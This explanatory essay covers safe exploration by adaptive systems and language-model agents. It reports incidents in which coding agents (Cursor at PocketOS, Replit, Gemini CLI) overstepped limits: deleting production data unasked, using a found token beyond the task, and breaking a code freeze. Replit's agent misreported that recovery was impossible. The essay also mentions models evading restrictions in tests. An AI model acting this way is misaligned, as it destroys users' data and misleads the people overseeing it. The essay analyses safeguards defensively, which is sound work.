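1. It divides the past data into two parts, and uses the first to find a promising new policy.
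2. With the second part, it estimates how well the new policy and the existing one would have done in each past episode. It does this by giving more weight to episodes in which the patient happened to receive the treatment that the policy would have chosen.
3. It fits a smooth curve through each policy's estimates and extends the curve into the future.
4. It measures the uncertainty of each forecast. To do so, it takes the gaps between the estimates and the curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve and makes a new forecast. Many repetitions give a range of forecasts.
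5. It switches only if the bottom of the new policy's range is above the top of the existing policy's range. Otherwise the existing policy stays in place.

Step 4 is known as the wild bootstrap. There are $2^k$ ways to flip $k$ signs, so it can produce about a million artificial histories from only 20 past episodes.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on simulations of type 1 diabetes treatment and a recommender system, varying how fast each environment changed. When nothing changed, their method and an ordinary safety test both kept the rate of worse policies within the 5% limit. When the environment changed, the ordinary test could exceed the limit, while their method stayed close to it.

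They also found that slow changes can be more misleading than fast ones. Suppose a new treatment's score has declined steadily from 80 to 70 over the past 1,000 episodes, while the existing treatment's score has stayed at 73. The new treatment is now 3 points worse and still declining, so a test that fits the trend would reject it. But a test that compares averages would recommend it, because its average over those episodes is 75.

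The guarantee assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly, and Chandak says the method might not suit abrupt changes. If a patient starts taking a steroid that raises blood sugar, the trend from before the drug is a poor guide to next week. The guarantee also only compares a new policy with the old prescription, so if the steroid makes the old prescription inadequate, an equally inadequate policy can pass the test. Finally, the 5% applies to each update. If 20 independent updates each have a 5% risk, the chance that at least one makes the treatment worse is about 64%.

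The method evaluates new policies on old data, without a separate trial for each one. But it can only compare treatments that past patients received, so those patients' treatments must have varied, deliberately or not.

Some medical trials let an algorithm vary the treatment while it learns. In the Oralytics trial, an algorithm decided when to send people phone messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. Its designers kept the probability of sending a message away from both 0 and 1, so the algorithm could never settle on one option. This helps it detect changes, and it is acceptable because an unhelpful message does little harm, but the same rule would be dangerous if one option were a large dose of insulin.

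US law also normally requires the Food and Drug Administration to review significant changes to a medical device after approval. Since December 2022, the agency has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This suits planned retraining, but a plan can't specify the right response to an unforeseen change in patients.

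### Cooling a building

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane used a learned policy to control the cooling at two real facilities. It saved about 9% of the energy at the first and 13% at the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

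Demand for cooling changes with occupancy, weather and wear on the machines. The agent therefore needs some current experience, and the survey explains how the agent's designers limited the risk of gathering it. The agent only recommends setpoints, such as a water temperature, which the building's existing controllers then try to maintain. Before each choice, it discards the actions that it can't rate as safe. It then chooses among the rest, usually picking the one with the lowest predicted energy use but occasionally exploring. If no action is left, it hands control back to the building's original rules.

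Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8°C. The predicted temperature is 7.8°C for one setting and 7.0°C for another, each with a margin of error of 0.5°C. The first could break the limit, so the agent may not choose it, even as an experiment. The second could reach 7.5°C at most, so the agent may choose it.

This check can fail in the same way as other shields that rely on a learned model. If a blocked filter makes the water 1.5°C warmer than predicted, the "safe" setting produces 8.5°C, and a margin based on old data doesn't account for the blockage. But buildings usually warm up slowly, and a thermometer shows the error early. If the temperature rises by 1°C every 20 minutes, the operators have an hour before it is 3°C too high. The margin for error would be much smaller in a vaccine store or a hospital operating theatre.

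The savings show that a carefully limited agent can be useful in a working building. But an average over a whole experiment can hide an afternoon of poor control, so the savings don't measure how well the agent copes with a sudden change. The survey also stresses that these were two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### How much room each system has for mistakes

The four sectors differ most in how long a mistake stays reversible:

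| System | Exploration in service | Time to correct a mistake | Warning signs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive X-15 | Constant, by raising the gain | Seconds | Oscillation, which noise can imitate and saturation can hide | Manual control, if the pilot disengages the system |
| Waymo cars on freeways | None reported | Seconds | Cones, signs, police cars | A safe stop, help from remote staff, or keeping the fleet off freeways |
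| Insulin treatment | Depends on how doctors or algorithms vary the doses | Minutes to hours | Blood sugar readings | The existing prescription |
| Building cooling | Occasional, among settings that pass a check | Often an hour or more | Temperature readings | The building's original rules |

The cooling agent had the most favourable conditions for exploration. It had time to correct mistakes, a direct measurement of the danger, and a fallback that took over without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The X-15 explored the most but had only seconds to correct a mistake, and its fallback needed a human decision during the emergency.

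Warning signs are useful only if the system responds to them correctly. A construction closure has many signs meant to be noticed, but the cars still drove in. The X-15's malfunction lights came on more than two minutes before the spin, and both the pilot and the ground controllers knew about them.

A fleet operator can also have a fallback that a single vehicle lacks. A car can't always stop safely in a freeway lane, so a minimal risk condition is harder to reach there than on a quiet street. But Waymo could withdraw all its cars from freeways and continue on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Withdrawing the cars prevents further incidents of the same kind, but not the first one.

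None of the published figures from these cases isolates the period just after a change. Waymo's crash rates are per mile, the cooling results are average energy savings, and the diabetes results come from a simulator. Estimating the risk of an unfamiliar construction closure, for example, would require knowing how many closures the cars met and how many they handled correctly. Three cars in a closure would be a rare failure if the fleet had passed thousands of closures safely, but a very common one if it had met only ten.

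## Language-model agents in unfamiliar software environments

A language-model agent lets a language model act on a computer. The model reads a request, writes a command, receives the result as text and writes the next command, until it treats the task as finished. Programmers use such agents to edit code, move files and manage the servers that hold a company's data. A mistake in this work can take effect within seconds, as on the X-15, but gathering information is much less risky. The delivery robot has to drive onto the ledge to find out how slippery it is, whereas a software agent can list the files in a folder without changing any of them.

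The terms used for the robot also apply here, with some adjustment. The model's habits from training, such as retrying a failed command with different settings, act as its policy. Its beliefs about files, permissions and tools act as its environment model. The same network produces both from its weights and the record of the task so far, so they aren't separate components. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so it can learn about an unfamiliar server only by exploring within the task, for example by reading a manual or running a harmless command to see the output. The agent loses what it learned when the task ends, unless it or its user saves notes.

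### Do agents look before they act?

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on assumptions from its training before it has gathered information about its environment. They measured how well agents explore in three text-only simulated worlds. ALFWorld is a household with objects to find and move, ScienceWorld has scientific rules to discover, and TextCraft has hidden recipes for making things. The agents had no task and were told to learn as much as possible in at most 100 steps.

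For each world, Ye and colleagues listed $M$ checkpoints, which are facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as where an object is or what a tool does. An agent's coverage is the share it found:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\,c_i \text{ found}\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the agent found checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 if it didn't. An agent that finds 7 of 20 checkpoints has 35% coverage.

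They also tested whether the exploration was useful. Each explorer wrote a summary of what it had found, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, read the summary before attempting tasks in the same world. The last column gives the change in its success rate compared with attempting the tasks directly:

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
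| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

The small models explored badly. In the household, Qwen3-4B stopped after an average of 19 of its 100 available steps. In ScienceWorld, it used 88 steps but found only 29% of the checkpoints. The small models' summaries made the second model slightly worse at its tasks, presumably because incomplete notes are a distraction. Ordinary training on tasks reduced coverage further, since it rewards finishing the task rather than learning where things are.

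Claude Opus 4.5, on the other hand, found nearly everything. With its notes, success in ScienceWorld rose from about 5% to about 17%. Poor exploration is therefore not a general trait of language models, and stronger models have come out since. But these agents were told to explore and had no other task, so the test doesn't show whether they would stop to explore in the middle of one.

(The small negative changes deserve little weight. Ye and colleagues state that Qwen3-4B carried out all the tasks, but the three results behind the Qwen2.5-7B average are identical to those that Qwen2.5-7B had when it did the tasks itself. The table may mix two set-ups.)

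Training can improve exploration. Ye and colleagues rewarded small models for coverage in one practice run out of six and for completing tasks in the other five. Qwen3-4B trained on tasks alone had an average success rate of 73.9%, or 73.5% when it explored first. With the mixed training, it averaged 77.2% without a separate exploration phase and 79.5% with one. The gain from exploring first was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, at 2.2 points.

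The difference is larger in failed attempts, where agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while those with mixed training repeated one 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of errors.

Ye and colleagues then altered the household by moving objects, adding distracting ones and changing what an agent has to do before an action works. This is the closest their study comes to a change after deployment. The agents trained only on tasks did much worse than before. Agents that had mixed training and explored first had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. In the ordinary household, however, notes from only ten steps of exploration made the second model less successful than it was without exploration, whichever agent had written them.

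### Learning what actions lead to

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace poor exploration to an agent's weak internal model of its environment. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on Frozen Lake, Sudoku and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each environment is shown as a grid of symbols that looks very little like the text the models had learned from.

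On the frozen lake, training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 17% to 22%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 49% to 31%. The model had become better at one route but worse at finding others, which Chen and colleagues call exploration collapse. All four small models they trained showed this drop on the frozen lake. The evidence from Sokoban is more mixed, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose for two of the four models.

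The remedy adds a plain description of the grid, with the coordinates of the player and other important objects, and a training stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model moves around the environment, writing down the current state and predicting the next one. It is then trained on these records, with its answers replaced by the correct ones. Success reached 60% on Sokoban, compared with 26% for ordinary training, and 71% on Frozen Lake, compared with 22%.

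Coordinates alone raised the success rate on Sokoban to 53%, so most of that gain came from making the grid readable. On the frozen lake they raised it only to 28%, and learning to predict the results of actions accounted for most of the remaining gain. This fits the idea that an agent explores better once it knows what its actions do. However, this training changes the weights, so it can't help an agent whose weights are already fixed when it encounters an unfamiliar server.

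Agents can do almost no lasting damage in these test worlds. Pushing a box into a corner ruins a game of Sokoban, but the next game starts afresh. Neither study reports how often its agents did damage, so both measure usefulness but not safety. High coverage could even be dangerous on a real server, because an agent rewarded for discovering what every tool does has a reason to try the one that deletes the database.

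### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described how a coding agent deleted its data. AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. In Crane's account, events went as follows:

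1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate set-up that programmers use for testing. Production is the live system that customers depend on.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains.
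4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, which ran without asking for confirmation. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it hadn't checked.
5. The volume held production data, along with the backups that Railway kept for it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

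Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately.

The two accounts differ on permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every token had full permissions. According to Abdelwahab, users could create tokens with narrower permissions, but the token creation process didn't make that option obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

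Railway recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery came two days after the loss. The deletion was therefore not a catastrophe in the strict sense of an error that no later action can repair, although the recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday.

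The agent's actions before it contacted Railway are less certain. Railway received the deletion command but presumably did not see the agent's earlier work, so the credential mismatch and the search for a token are known only from Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery.

### A code freeze and a missing folder

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case that came to light in July 2025, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, then asked about restoring the data. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the agent answered that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway,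 and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

A few days later, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.

If there is no folder called "project", a command to move a file to "project" usually renames the file "project". The next file moved there gets the same name and replaces the first. After ten such moves, only the tenth file remains, under the name "project". Gupta reportedly lost all but one of his files this way, and attempts to recover them reportedly failed.

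Every move after the failed command made the loss worse but probably looked like a success to the agent. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that in both cases the agent also failed to repair its own mistake.

Such losses have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and deleted it, and backups restored only part of the data.

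### Exploration, improvisation or a confident mistake

"Improvisation" is a better term than "exploration" or "confident mistake" for an agent getting past an obstacle with a step nobody asked for. The same action can still be both an improvisation and a confident mistake.

In the PocketOS deletion, if Crane's account is right, the agent improvised by deleting storage in response to a credential problem, and it was confidently wrong about what the deletion would affect. Deleting the volume was not exploration, because there is no sign that the agent did it to find something out. Its search for a token was closer to exploration. The agent destroyed nothing by reading files, but doing so gave it the ability to delete data.

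Gemini CLI clearly made a confident mistake. Gupta had asked it to move the files into a new folder, and its steps would have been right if the folder had existed. Replit's agent is harder to classify because the accounts show that it broke the freeze but not why. The deletion was most likely improvisation, but the agent's claim that nothing could be restored was a confident mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that affected real systems during tests they had been told were isolated. Their behavior looks more like a confident mistake than exploration, although Anthropic later found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

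That later finding also bears on the explanation the agent gave Crane. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's admission that it had relied too heavily on what its model "said it believed". A model writes such an explanation after it acts, and the explanation may be plausible without describing what caused the action. The guess about staging is a reasonable hypothesis, but the agent's confession doesn't prove it.

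None of these environments is known to have changed while the agent was working. Like the robot on a new floor, the agents could still act on old habits, but those actions might not suit the new environment. Banning experiments probably wouldn't have prevented any of the three losses. At PocketOS and in Gupta's case, the agent needed to explore more, without changing anything.

### Which safeguards would have helped

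The table gives the likely effect of four safeguards in each case, judging from the published accounts:

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only inspection first | Likely to help, if the agent had looked up the volume and the manual | Unclear, since the freeze already forbade changes | Would have revealed the missing folder |
| Reversible operations | Missing from the route the agent used, though Railway could still recover the data | Worked | Missing |
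| Narrow permissions | A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked it, if the agent could only read the live database | Little help, since the task was to move files |
| Confirmation by a person | Likely to help | Likely to help | Helps only if the person spots the missing folder |

Inspection takes the least effort of these. Listing the contents of Gupta's desktop after the failed command would have shown that the new folder didn't exist. dev.ua reports that Gupta blamed the lack of a checking step. At PocketOS, reading Railway's documentation would also have helped. Another Railway customer's volume was deleted on April 13, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a staff member quoted the documentation's warning that the command permanently deletes a volume and all its data.

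Inspection helps only if the agent chooses to do it and does it well. Claude Opus 4.6, the model at PocketOS, is a later version of the model that found nearly 90% of the checkpoints when Ye and colleagues told it to explore. An agent that can explore evidently won't always check before it deletes something. A designer can remove the choice by building the check into the tool, which could, for example, refuse to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist.

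Written rules, like voluntary inspection, work only if the agent complies. Crane had given the agent safety rules and argued that it broke them. In its explanation, the agent quoted two rules. One told it never to guess, and the agent said it had broken that rule. The other forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. Rules that list forbidden commands are likely to leave such gaps in an unfamiliar environment, because their author has to anticipate every way to destroy something.

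Making operations reversible limits harm even when the agent's beliefs are wrong. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through its programming interface could now be undone for 48 hours, as on its website. This would have reduced the incident to a short interruption, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The 48-hour window would help less if an agent deleted an old archive that nobody opens for a month. A backup also has to survive the agent's mistake, and one that is deleted along with the original is no more useful than a shield that relies on the same outdated model as the robot it protects.

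Railway's change also shows how an agent's knowledge of software can become outdated. A model trained before the change may still treat these deletions as permanent, which would only make it too careful. But if a provider removed an undo period, a model that remembered the old rule could delete something it wrongly believed it could restore.

Narrow permissions also limit an agent regardless of what it believes. Abdelwahab's list of access types includes three that limit where a token works: the whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project. A token for staging alone would have made the agent's guess correct. A token for the production environment might still have allowed it to delete the volume, even though PocketOS needed the token only to manage domains. Crane therefore asks for tokens that also limit which operations they allow. But an agent with narrow permissions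 will sometimes be unable to finish legitimate work, and it must then stop and ask instead of looking for another token.

When an agent asks for confirmation before its riskiest steps, the user acts as its mentor for those steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users decide which actions need their permission, but that some prefer to let it make more decisions itself, partly to save time. Suppose an agent runs 300 commands in an afternoon, three of which delete something, and each approval takes ten seconds. Approving only the three deletions would take 30 seconds, whereas approving every command would take 50 minutes, and the user would soon stop reading them.

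This requires a reliable way to recognise destructive commands, but the moves that overwrote Gupta's files wouldn't have looked like deletions. Approval also has to come before the action, because people can't react fast enough to stop it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The available measurements concern the models more than these safeguards. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). In tests that imitated work in Claude Code, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's output (a "prefill"), so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't show how often either one acts destructively in ordinary use.

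Anthropic monitored actual use and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Ten million outputs could still include up to 1,000 attempts, and the figure doesn't separate harmless attempts from those that destroyed something. To measure how much a safeguard helps, testers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, and count the irreversible losses.
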